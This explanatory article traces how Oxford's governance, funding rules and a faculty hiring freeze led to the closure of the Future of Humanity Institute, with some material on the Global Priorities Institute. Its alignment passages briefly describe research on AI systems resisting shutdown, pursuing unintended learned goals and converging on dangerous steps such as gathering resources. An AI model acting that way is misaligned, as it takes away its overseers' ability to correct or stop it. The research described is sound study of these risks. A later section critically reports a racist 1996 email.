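# The closures of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute

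## What were the two institutes, and how does Oxford house research centres?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research centres at the University of Oxford. FHI, which opened in 2005, studied humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to them, including those from advanced artificial intelligence. GPI, which opened in 2018, studied how people who want to do good should choose between causes. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after years of conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 with little public explanation. Both closures are hard to follow without knowing who at Oxford may hire a researcher, accept a grant or let a contract lapse.

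### What each institute was for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for only three years. He recruited researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics to work on what FHI called "big-picture questions for human civilization" in the closing statement on its website. The plan was as much to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures as to study these questions.

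Money for such a place was hard to find. In FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, was surprised that it ever started. Academic funders like work that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in a discipline, and FHI began with none of these. The first grant came from James Martin, a technology writer who had given Oxford the money for a new school devoted to the problems of the 21st century.

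The philosopher Hilary Greaves was GPI's first director. The institute also sat in the Faculty of Philosophy, and it drew on economics and psychology as well. According to its own history, GPI's mission was to address unresolved questions that matter to people seeking to do the most good, with "good" understood impartially, so that nobody's welfare counts for more because of who they are. While FHI looked for shelter from the pressures of academic life, GPI wanted from the start to persuade other academics, on their own terms, to take up these questions.

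### The ideas they worked on

FHI was best known for its work on existential risk, which means any risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even if everyone survived it.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders usually argue that future people matter no less than people alive now and could vastly outnumber them, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction might outweigh large benefits today. Philosophers dispute this, including within the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), whose list of publications has both "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Greaves and William MacAskill, and David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk".

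Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and to act on the findings. A member might ask whether a donation would do more against malaria, factory farming or the next pandemic. Global priorities research is the academic study of which problems deserve the most attention from people with that aim. It includes abstract questions, such as how to weigh a certain benefit against a tiny chance of an enormous one.

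AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Researchers at both institutes worked on one part of this problem: a system built to achieve a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote about "safely interruptible agents" with Laurent Orseau in 2016, and Elliott Thornley of GPI later treated shutdown as a puzzle for decision theory, the formal study of rational choice.

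### Faculties, divisions and colleges

Oxford is a federation. According to the University of Oxford's *How we are run*, it has 36 colleges, each self-governing under its own charter, and three societies that work much like colleges. They select, house and tutor undergraduates. The University sets the courses and examinations, supervises graduate students and awards the degrees. Research centres such as FHI and GPI belong to the University, even where their members also hold college fellowships.

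The university's sovereign body is Congregation, a kind of parliament with just over 5,000 members, most of them academics and senior staff. Council is the main executive body. Below Council, the departments, faculties and research centres are grouped into four divisions, which take the day-to-day decisions on finance and planning, according to the University of Oxford's *Governance and finance*. The university places Philosophy in the Humanities Division, with Classics, History and Music, and Computer Science in another division. When FHI hired technical AI safety researchers, they therefore joined a humanities faculty.

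Each division has a board. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), the board has general oversight of budgets, space and staffing, and of fund-raising and relations with outside funders in its subjects. Operational responsibility for budgets, space and staffing passes down to "sub-units", meaning faculties and departments, and the board checks their work against agreed plans.

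In the 2026 version of the regulations, the Humanities Board consists of the head of the division, the chairs of the faculty boards, deputies or nominees from most faculties, two people whom the colleges appoint, and up to four co-opted members. Philosophy has two seats, for its chair and vice-chair. The Humanities Board reserves no places for research staff, whereas the boards for medicine and for the mathematical, physical and life sciences do, and one of the medical places is specifically for a researcher on external funds. A centre director who wanted the division to overrule the Faculty would therefore be appealing to a body on which the Faculty had votes and the centre usually did not.

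Some bodies cut across this structure, including the Oxford Martin School, originally called the James Martin 21st Century School. It funded interdisciplinary institutes, put them in contact with one another and, as Sandberg recalled, pressed them to explain how their research could change anything in the world. Within the School, FHI's task was to look ahead for long-term issues, while the other institutes took narrower ones. FHI still kept its account in the Faculty of Philosophy, which remained its administrative home after the School's founding money ran out. FHI was probably based there largely because of its neighbours, as well as Bostrom's own discipline. For a long time it developed within and alongside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford centre founded in 2003, and the two shared offices.

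### What a host faculty controls

The University is the legal employer of everyone who works in its centres, but it exercises that role through its divisions and departments. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 3 of 2004* (2004), divisional boards are responsible for employing academic staff, such as associate professors, and departments are responsible for employing "academic-related" and support staff. Oxford's personnel guidance places researchers funded by outside grants in the academic-related group, so the host faculty was the employing authority for most people at a centre like FHI.

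The host has only partial control over staffing. Council's People Committee sets the terms of employment, the pay scales and the rules for grading posts. A faculty can choose its researchers' job titles, but under a University of Oxford code of practice, formal titles such as "professor" need the division's consent. The central personnel office must authorise any contract of employment in writing before a head of department issues it. The host still has considerable influence, because a new post needs its agreement and its administrators' time. It can also influence who is hired. Sandberg wrote that in FHI's early years, outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels, and the institute felt some pressure to hire people whose output other academics would recognise.

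Grants pass through more hands than posts do. The University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010), in the version of August 2023, lay down most of the route:

- Researchers submit every application for outside research funds through Research Services, a central office, which also negotiates the terms.
- The University reviews any award of £20,000 or more to decide whether the source is acceptable. Doubtful cases go to a special committee.
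- Research Services accepts the award. According to a list of its staff's duties from the University of Oxford, the office then instructs the University's accountants to set the money up in the books.
- The department's own administrators open the project in the accounting system and send the lead researcher a code. Without the code there is normally no spending.

The University of Oxford's *Successful applications* describes the last step. The primary-care department wrote this guidance for its own staff, so the Faculty of Philosophy may have done things somewhat differently. It also warns that negotiating large, complex contracts can take several months, although an early code can often let work begin. Philanthropic gifts for general purposes go through the Development Office instead, and again nobody may accept more than £20,000, or agree conditions, without consulting that office.

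A centre's director therefore cannot accept a research grant, and is not usually the person who answers for the money. A lead researcher is responsible to the "head of unit", who for a centre inside a faculty is the faculty's head. The head of unit must make sure that an award covers the commitments that come with it. They should also try to recover the full economic cost of the research, which includes buildings and administration as well as salaries, and consider the effect on the unit if a funder will not pay it. A head of unit can approve spending of up to £100,000, a divisional board up to £1 million, and the University's planning committee up to £5 million. Council decides on anything larger.

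These duties give a host reasons for caution unrelated to its opinion of the research. A gift that a donor may see as pure gain for the university also leaves the faculty with contracts to issue, accounts to keep and overheads to cover, and a small humanities faculty has few administrators to do this work. But a host can also use these duties to stop a centre's growth, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is doing that or is short of administrative capacity.

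The power to close a centre is the hardest to locate. Divisional boards consider proposals to reorganise faculties and departments and make a recommendation to Council, but their listed powers do not include closing a centre within a faculty. In practice, closure seems to rest on the ordinary powers over staff, space and budgets, and a host that holds these can close a centre without any special procedure.

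### External funding and fixed-term contracts

Universities pay for permanent posts from income they expect to continue, such as fees, endowments and regular public funds. External funding, which consists of grants and gifts, pays for staff for a limited time. FHI relied on external funding throughout, first from the Martin School and later mainly from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism that was also a major funder of GPI.

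Under its financial regulations, the University of Oxford cannot give an externally funded employee a contract that runs past the date to which the funds fully cover the post. If a grant has two years left, the University can hire a new researcher for two years at most. The only exception is an open-ended contract that the University can terminate, typically when the funding stops. Such a contract has no set end date, but it brings in no new income.

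A fixed-term contract, which ends on a set date unless renewed, needs a stated reason. The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* lists six reasons. One closely fits centres like these, because it covers posts that depend on an external research grant and have "no expectation that the work will continue" once that funding ends. Each renewal needs its own justification, and where there is none for a fixed term, Oxford's *Contract type* directs departments towards open-ended contracts.

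The department largely decides what happens as a contract nears its end date. It should look at least twelve months ahead so that there is time to find other funding. Four months before the end, it considers alternatives to letting the contract expire. At three months it must tell the employee that the post is at risk, and at one month it sends a letter confirming the end. Employees with at least two years' service can ask for help finding another job at Oxford, and they receive redundancy pay if their post no longer exists.

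Throughout the process, the department must consider whether the need for the post has "ceased or diminished", judged against the original reason for the fixed term. For researchers, the procedure gives the example of a project that has finished or a grant that has ended with no further funding. It gives no example of a department choosing not to renew a contract while money for the work is still available. Oxford requires a fair and transparent reason in every case, and a department may not use the expiry of a contract to remove someone for poor performance, which requires a separate process.

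Whatever its reputation, a centre whose staff are all on such terms lasts only as long as its longest contract, unless a funder agrees to pay again and the host agrees to take the money and extend the posts. A sympathetic faculty cannot simply keep paying the staff until the next grant arrives. If the faculty expects to spend more than it receives, it needs permission from the body above it and, unless it is drawing on its own savings, a plan to recover the deficit, normally within three years.

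The host's consent is the easier of the two to overlook, because a faculty can withhold it just by stopping a centre from raising money and hiring. Nobody loses a job immediately, but the existing contracts expire, researchers who can find something more secure leave early, and after a few years little of the centre remains. The Faculty of Philosophy imposed such a freeze on FHI in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

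## How did the Future of Humanity Institute do its research inside a university?

FHI relied on outside funding and short contracts for almost nineteen years, and its director, Nick Bostrom, made both part of how he ran it. Nearly all the evidence about how this worked comes from people who worked at FHI or funded it. Most of the figures below come from Sandberg's final report, which he warns is neither unbiased nor complete.

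### The working model

FHI's researchers did not have to teach. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that over time they also felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic venues. Bostrom compared his staff to jewels and told Ough that he wanted to create a setting where they could work "with the smallest possible number of distractions". He guarded his own time too, arriving in the afternoon and working into the small hours. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs during five years at FHI, said she had knocked on his door only seven or eight times.

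The institute held very few meetings about plans or organisation. People met to discuss ideas or present research, often informally, in a central room lined with whiteboards. Sandberg writes that he often didn't reach his office on arrival because someone drew him into a conversation about research.

In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called the research agenda "opportunistic". FHI would take up questions that could be analyzed and where new insight would most help humanity navigate its future. Ten years later, FHI said on its website that a question had to be critically important and unduly neglected, and that FHI had to have some idea how to answer it. It was often unclear whether a question met the last condition, and much of the work was finding out whether a topic could be researched at all.

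FHI's researchers first tried to produce a nontrivial result on a topic, so that others would believe more were possible. They then ran workshops, proposed research directions and recruited people. Once the topic had enough support elsewhere, FHI left it to others and looked for a new one. The ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, went through all these stages. It was FHI's main subject in the early years, partly funded by a European Union grant that ran from 2006 to 2008. By about 2010 the academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and FHI judged that AI and global catastrophes mattered more. Most of the group moved on, although Sandberg continued to publish on enhancement.

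This habit probably hurt FHI's standing with its hosts. The Faculty of Philosophy saw each topic mainly while it was pre-paradigmatic, with no agreed methods, questions or standards of success, and FHI tended to leave a topic at about the time it became easier for other academics to judge.

FHI also published its own technical reports, which, according to its *Archived Papers*, covered papers that were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. It published 26 between 2008 and 2024, including Sandberg's final report. Some later appeared in journals. "Racing to the Precipice", a model of competition between AI developers, was a technical report in 2013 and a journal article in 2016. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world", whereas the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious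 journals.

### Contracts of two or three years

Sandberg writes that FHI hired people for two or three years at a time because firing someone at Oxford is "basically impossible", so only a short contract let it take a chance on an unusual candidate and part with them if the fit was poor. He guesses, without giving a count, that FHI offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. The guess may include people in two-year training posts who never expected to stay. The practice is in tension with Oxford's current rule against letting a contract lapse because of poor performance, although an expiring grant would often have been an acceptable reason not to renew.

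Sandberg also argues that short contracts selected people who loved the work over "careerists". This seems too generous to the policy. A mid-career lecturer with two children may love the work just as much and still refuse to give up a permanent post for two years at FHI. Short contracts favour people who can take the risk, mostly young people without dependants, and keep out those with the most experience of supervising others. FHI was already short of such people because Oxford's administrative rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from outside philosophy.

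The policy makes more sense for untested junior researchers, particularly those with unusual backgrounds, because a long commitment would have been risky for both sides. Sandberg arrived in January 2006 and was still there when FHI closed, as were the philosopher Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, an engineer and pioneer of nanotechnology, according to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025). In practice, FHI had a small core who stayed for a decade or more and a larger group of younger people who left sooner.

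### The money

In its first few years FHI employed only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it still had to publish in academic journals. An FHI report from the time lists 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, with another 32 in preparation, as well as 43 articles and book chapters and five books. Four people could hardly have written all this in twenty months, so the list probably includes work by associates and co-authors elsewhere. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of it may have been written to fulfil grants. He quotes an online comment by someone at FHI who complained that, for lack of unrestricted gifts, "we have to chase academic funding pots", and worried that private donors would then hold the less relevant work against the institute.

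Sandberg's report gives these main sources of income:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through the Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| A private donor, as a supplement to that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, an insurance and reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| Other private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
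| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk | 2015 | $1.8m |
| European Research Council | by 2017 | €2m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m |

The first five rows show the income that Sandberg lists for 2005 to 2016. They total about £4.4m, or £4.2m if the other private gifts already include the £225,000. The 2018 grant was about three times that total. It was meant to cover three years, at roughly £4.4m a year, so FHI could expect as much in one year as Sandberg lists for the eleven years to 2016. His list somewhat understates the earlier income, because it leaves out research grants from the European Union, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute. The last two were worth something like £3m together, and the 2018 grant is still almost twice the total when they are included.

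The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes a gift of "up to" £13.3m, with £6m committed at the start and further money for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* likewise describes part of the award as conditional on successful hiring. The foundation last updated the amount in January 2021, when it had committed $12.3m of the total. FHI could hire only with the Faculty's cooperation, so the Faculty had some control over the size of the largest gift in its own history. A large part of the money remained unspent.

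Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, also made smaller grants for doctoral students, biosecurity, research scholars and administration. Its grants database lists eight awards to FHI, totalling about $20.4m.

Looking back, Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large amount of funding. Two projects from before the big grants illustrate this.

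### An insurance project and a book

Amlin, an insurer, brought FHI a problem with the computer models that insurers use to estimate their losses from hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. Only three firms supplied the important models, according to a University of Oxford article on later research into the subject. Every model is sometimes wrong. Companies that use different models tend to make mistakes at different times, but if they all rely on the same one, a single disaster could cause many of them to fail together.

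FHI had no background in insurance. MS Amlin's *Computer models* reports that Sandberg, a neuroscientist, had known nothing about the subject until a couple of years before. He and his colleagues studied how shared models link the fortunes of companies that appear independent, how uneven checking for errors produces subtly biased models, and how underwriters' own biases add to the problem. In November 2015 a working party of 30 volunteers, including academics, insurers, brokers, regulators and firms that sell the models, published a white paper. The Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) explains that the paper introduced a scorecard for measuring how much systemic risk a company's use of models creates.

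FHI's insurance research for Amlin was a success by the usual standards of contract research. It had a deadline, a sponsor with a real problem, and a product that the industry could try out. As far as Sandberg knows, it was also the Oxford philosophy department's first industry collaboration. Yet he calls it "not a natural fit" with FHI's interests, and Ough writes that FHI was obliged to do insurance research because it had taken Amlin's money. FHI later passed the subject to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford, and the mathematicians Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer then published a journal article about it with colleagues.

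Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had a much less orderly history. In 2009 he began a book about existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. That chapter kept growing because the risks from systems much more intelligent than people, especially those that could improve themselves, were a larger subject than he had expected. It became a research project and then a separate book. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers on points that came up. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, and FHI hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. The book appeared in 2014 and became a bestseller, and FHI's income rose substantially afterwards. Ord wrote the general book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, which was published in 2020.

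A funder with fixed milestones would almost certainly have preferred the insurance project. An application in 2009 would have promised a different book, and at a review in 2011 or 2012 Bostrom would have had to explain why most of its chapters were unwritten. The book he did write also took five years from start to publication, longer than any contract FHI normally gave its staff, so a junior researcher could not have counted on finishing such a book there.

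Still, *Superintelligence* doesn't show that milestones are foolish, because people choose it as an example for its success, and nobody has published a list of the FHI projects that came to nothing. By 2012, a patient reviewer could also have looked at a draft of the book and at journal articles that had come out of the same discussions. Bostrom needed a funder that would let him change the subject halfway through, and the Martin School's money allowed that. Its second large grant, for 2012 to 2014, was for work on "long-range technological change" and its possible social effects, a topic broad enough to cover almost anything Bostrom might have written.

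It is less clear that FHI could have managed without the other kind of project, because Amlin supplied about a fifth of its listed income up to 2016.

### Growth and the Research Scholars Programme

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, not counting interns, summer fellows and visitors. New arrivals could set up their own groups with wide autonomy. One group, for example, worked on biological risks. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set up another in 2017 to work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that might steer the development of AI. It became the largest team at FHI.

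Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) explains why the foundation gave FHI £1.6m just before the expansion, when FHI's budget was about £1m a year. Of this, £1m was to raise FHI's unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to £1.327m. The larger reserves let FHI make job offers without waiting for grant decisions and keep people on between grants, which made its short contracts somewhat less insecure.

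The foundation considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output, but thought that junior researchers, who got little attention from senior figures, might have chosen better projects with more guidance. Bostrom produced a substantial fraction of FHI's most important work, but his salary was already secure and he gave junior staff little of his time, so extra funding might bring much less than a proportional gain. The foundation also considered FHI's expertise in machine learning and biotechnology somewhat limited. These criticisms carry weight because the funder was sympathetic and FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication.

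The 2018 grant partly answered them. Its largest parts paid for biosecurity, AI governance and a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, so that FHI's growth would depend less on Bostrom. Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme began that year. FHI had found that its job applicants were often too attached to narrow topics, and very few of its own researchers had taken a direct academic path to their work. Cotton-Barratt described a "chicken and egg problem" to Times Higher Education in *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021): young researchers go where there are already grants, supervisors and colleagues who can recognise good work, and an important question that nobody studies has none of these.

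Scholars received a salary for two years and spent most of their time on projects of their own choice. They did not need much research experience, and they could abandon the proposals in their applications. In other respects the programme had more structure than FHI as a whole. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* describes:

- up to four optional projects a year, each lasting six weeks under a supervisor
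- a larger project of three to six months in the second year
- a meeting with a personal adviser every fortnight
- a review every quarter, with an advisory board that the scholar picked

According to the same page, the programme was a poor fit for people who wanted detailed management or already knew what they wanted to work on. The page also lists what it describes as a selection of work the programme was proud of. This includes contributions to a study in *Science* of how well government measures slowed COVID-19, and to "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper on how a trained AI system might come to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on. A reader of the *Times Higher Education* article doubted that "sitting around for 2 years dreaming" would accomplish much. These results suggest that the researchers were not idle, but FHI ran no comparison to show whether the same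 people would have done as well in ordinary research posts.

As FHI grew, its lack of organisation also became harder to sustain. Sandberg writes that a group of this size needs more internal structure than a small one, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to build it without either slowing down or leaving too much with the people at the top.

### The main ideas

Much of FHI's work consisted of naming and clearly defining problems that people had met before only in particular cases. Bostrom used "information hazard" for true information that can do harm when it spreads, such as a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. A "crucial consideration" is a consideration that would radically change which course of action looks best. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has achieved the right kind of global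 coordination.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. Suppose releasing a piece of research would do harm, and each laboratory able to release it has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If the laboratories judge independently, the chance that at least one of *n* releases it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one laboratory, 41% for five and 65% for ten. The harm can happen even if nobody is reckless or malicious. They recommended that members of such a group defer to one another's judgement, or better, build institutions in which they can decide together.

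Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg found a similar problem in estimates of very small risks. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet, but one in a thousand calculations of this kind contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake then matters far more than the calculated risk, and the published figure is a poor guide to the real risk. They applied the argument to particle accelerators and concluded that earlier safety analyses had been somewhat flawed.

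FHI has a stronger claim to some of these ideas than to others. Sandberg's list of concepts "originally invented at FHI" includes existential risk and astronomical waste, the enormous loss of future value that delay or extinction might cause. Bostrom had published on them in 2002 and 2003, before the institute opened. In such cases FHI developed the idea and found other people to work on it. Sandberg also acknowledges that outside associates often did most of the work to build a field.

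Most of FHI's work on AI dates from before large language models were in general use, when few mainstream researchers thought that AI would soon transform the world. Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong set out the "orthogonality thesis", that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour. The companion thesis of "instrumental convergence" holds that systems with very different goals can have reasons to take the same dangerous steps, such as gathering resources. FHI also surveyed AI experts on when machines would match human abilities, and found little agreement. "Racing to the Precipice" showed how developers might neglect safety if the first to succeed would take everything.

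FHI had no single position on what advanced AI would look like. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that companies would more probably build many separate AI services for particular tasks than one powerful agent with goals of its own. He argued that these services could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence with fewer of the dangers.

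## What happened between the Future of Humanity Institute and its faculty?

FHI had its largest grant and its largest staff between 2018 and the start of the pandemic. By June 2022 its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level, and it closed less than two years later. Most of the detail about those years comes from FHI's side, in its closing statement, Sandberg's final report and Ough's interviews, which were mainly with former staff. The Faculty of Philosophy has not published its account. Chris Timpson, who chaired the Faculty's board from 2018 to 2022, declined to speak to Ough, and the University answered his detailed list of questions with a statement it had already given to the press. The main dates are fairly secure because FHI's sources agree on them, but the Faculty's aims are much harder to establish.

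### A new chair and a freeze

Several FHI staff told Ough that relations got worse when Timpson, a philosopher of physics, became chair in 2018. They may be right, but that year Open Philanthropy also made its £13.3m grant, and FHI started the Research Scholars Programme and a set of doctoral scholarships. The Faculty then had many more posts to approve and accounts to keep, so any new chair would have had more FHI business to deal with than the last one.

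In 2019, FHI staff brainstormed threats to the institute itself in a shared document and voted on the ideas. One participant told Ough that many people had suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Bostrom told Ough that he now wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. He remembers a stream of new rules, limits and procedures in those years, "everything instituted to throw sand into the gears".

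According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the Faculty froze its fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the University. These are probably the same decision, since the University employs people largely through its faculties. Neither the Faculty nor the University has published the terms of the freeze, so outsiders do not know who decided on it, what reason they gave or how long they meant it to last. FHI could not take on new staff or research scholars, although it occasionally negotiated an exception.

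Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freeze and the measures around it were designed to throttle FHI's work. Sandberg also writes that much of the 2018 grant stayed unspent, first because of "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring" and then because of the freezes. Hiring was apparently slow even before the freezes, for much the same reason Oxford later gave Bostrom for closing the institute.

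### Why a freeze does so much damage to a centre like FHI

A department of permanent staff can go through a two-year hiring freeze without much visible harm, because it loses only the people who retire or move elsewhere. FHI's staff were on short contracts, so it had to keep recruiting just to stay the same size.

To illustrate how quickly a centre shrinks when it can't replace staff, suppose it has 40 people on contracts of two and a half years, with end dates spread evenly. These figures are not a reconstruction of FHI's staff list. Suppose also that the centre renews 30% of contracts as they end, which is Sandberg's guess for FHI. Sixteen contracts end each year, and the centre renews about five and loses about eleven people. Without replacements, the number of staff left after *t* years is 40 − 11.2*t*, until every original contract has come up for renewal. After that, the renewed contracts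 start to run out as well.

| Time since the freeze began | Staff left if the centre renews 30% | Staff left if the centre renews 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| 1 year | 29 | 34 |
| 18 months | 23 | 30 |
| 2 years | 18 | 27 |
| 2½ years | 12 | 24 |
| 5 years | 4 | 14 |

The last column shows a higher retention rate, because a centre that cannot replace people will probably try to keep more of them than usual, if its host allows it. Even at that rate, the centre loses a quarter of its staff in eighteen months without dismissing anyone.

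Ough reports that FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level in June 2022, about eighteen months after the freeze began. He gives no number for either year. FHI's budget at the start of 2017 was about £1m, which would hardly have paid for more than twenty people after pensions and overheads. On that rough estimate, FHI shrank at least as fast as in the 30% column, despite occasional exceptions to the freeze, partly because its largest team left together in 2021.

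The table also makes no distinction between staff, but those who leave early are often the people junior colleagues came to work with. Sandberg writes that because of the freeze FHI lost its lead researchers and "especially the promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers". The Research Scholars Programme was the part of FHI most exposed to the freeze, because its posts lasted two years and without a new intake it would have no scholars left by the end of that time.

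The fundraising ban probably mattered less at first, since FHI had a large grant it could not spend. It would have mattered more as that grant neared its end, since no contract could outlast its funding.

### Departures and a new building

The AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it did so "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" from the Faculty's administration. Outside the University it could raise money and hire people without the Faculty's consent. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, also resigned, and he criticised Bostrom's management in his resignation letter.

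FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to tell the vice-chancellor, who runs the University, that the institute should have more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. He gives no date, but places it between the freeze and Cotton-Barratt's resignation. Open Philanthropy had a fair reason to ask, because it had promised FHI millions of pounds that the institute was unable to use. But a university can see a donor who wants to change how a research centre is governed as overstepping, and the Faculty was unlikely to welcome a complaint about it from FHI's main funder.

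Also in 2021, FHI moved from Littlegate House, in the centre of Oxford, to Trajan House, an office building on the outskirts. It shared the building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and several like-minded non-profits. These organisations were a good fit for FHI's research, but the move took its staff away from the Uehiro Centre, the other philosophy centre, which they had been close to since the beginning. They also lost their central room lined with whiteboards. Boxes stood unopened in the new offices for months, and Ough reports that senior staff came in less often than before.

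Despite the freeze, FHI's remaining staff still produced work that people outside Oxford wanted, so the shrinking institute could look healthy from the outside for a year or two. Its researchers helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how well Britain could withstand extreme risks. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted Ord's *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly that year. FHI also started a programme under the philosopher Robert Long on whether AI systems might be sentient, and what that would mean for ethics and policy.

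FHI was clearly in decline by 2022. It lost the ability to update its own website, according to Sandberg, who does not explain why. Tanya Singh, who had kept much of the administration going and sometimes worked 22 hours in a day, left in June. She described the period to Ough as "death by a thousand paper cuts". The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Singh's departure was a serious loss because FHI had to negotiate every exception to the freeze and now had fewer people to do it.

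### FTX and a change of chair

That summer many people at Trajan House, including FHI staff, were travelling to and from the Bahamas. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, was there planning enormous donations to longtermist causes. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI in 2019, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

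It is unclear how FTX money could have helped FHI inside Oxford, where the institute was not free to raise funds and could not spend what it already had. The money might have paid for FHI to operate outside the University. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a month later than Ough says. Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers on a huge scale, and the scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of people and institutions close to it, including FHI. Ough imagines that the Faculty was disgruntled, but he reports nothing that anyone there said or did about the scandal.

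The Faculty had changed its leadership that autumn. In *Oxford Philosophy 2022* (2022), the magazine of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, Timpson announced that he would hand over to Ursula Coope, a professor of ancient philosophy. His last column did not mention FHI and was mostly about the national assessment used to divide government research money between universities. Oxford's philosophers had done very well in it, but Timpson wrote that the Faculty relied "on our own internal judgements of value, and of excellence" for the value and direction of its research.

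The freeze therefore began when Timpson was chair, but Coope had taken over by the time FHI closed. She was still in office in 2026, when she said in the magazine of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (2026) that she would step down that autumn. If the trouble had been mainly between FHI and Timpson, his departure could have ended it, but nothing in FHI's accounts suggests that relations improved.

### The 1996 email

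On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had written 26 years earlier. He was a 23-year-old student when he sent it to the Extropians, an online mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. According to Ough, Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, had found the email, and Bostrom decided to publish it first when he heard that it was about to come out.

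The email was part of a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. Bostrom wrote that he liked blunt statements, and gave as an example a sentence saying that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it true. He added that he did not dislike black people or think it fair to treat them badly, but that most people would hear the sentence as hatred. He used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear. He argued that speaking this way might suit members of the list but would put off everyone else.

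In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the message disgusting and said he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that it did not accurately represent his views, "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the email that he believed the claim. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. He left the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups to people with more relevant knowledge. He rejected eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but supported wide parental choice over genetic screening.

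The Daily Beast pointed out in *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* that his apology did not explicitly cover the substance of his remarks about IQ. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague told Ough it was "insensitive".

*Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, is the best record of the Faculty's response. A spokesperson said that the University and the Faculty were investigating and the University condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". On 13 January the Faculty published a short statement on its website. The statement said the Faculty was committed to academic freedom of speech and did not moderate its members' opinions, but expected certain standards of behaviour and had no room for hate speech. Without naming Bostrom, the Faculty Board rejected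 both the views in the email and the "abhorrent language" in which he had expressed them.

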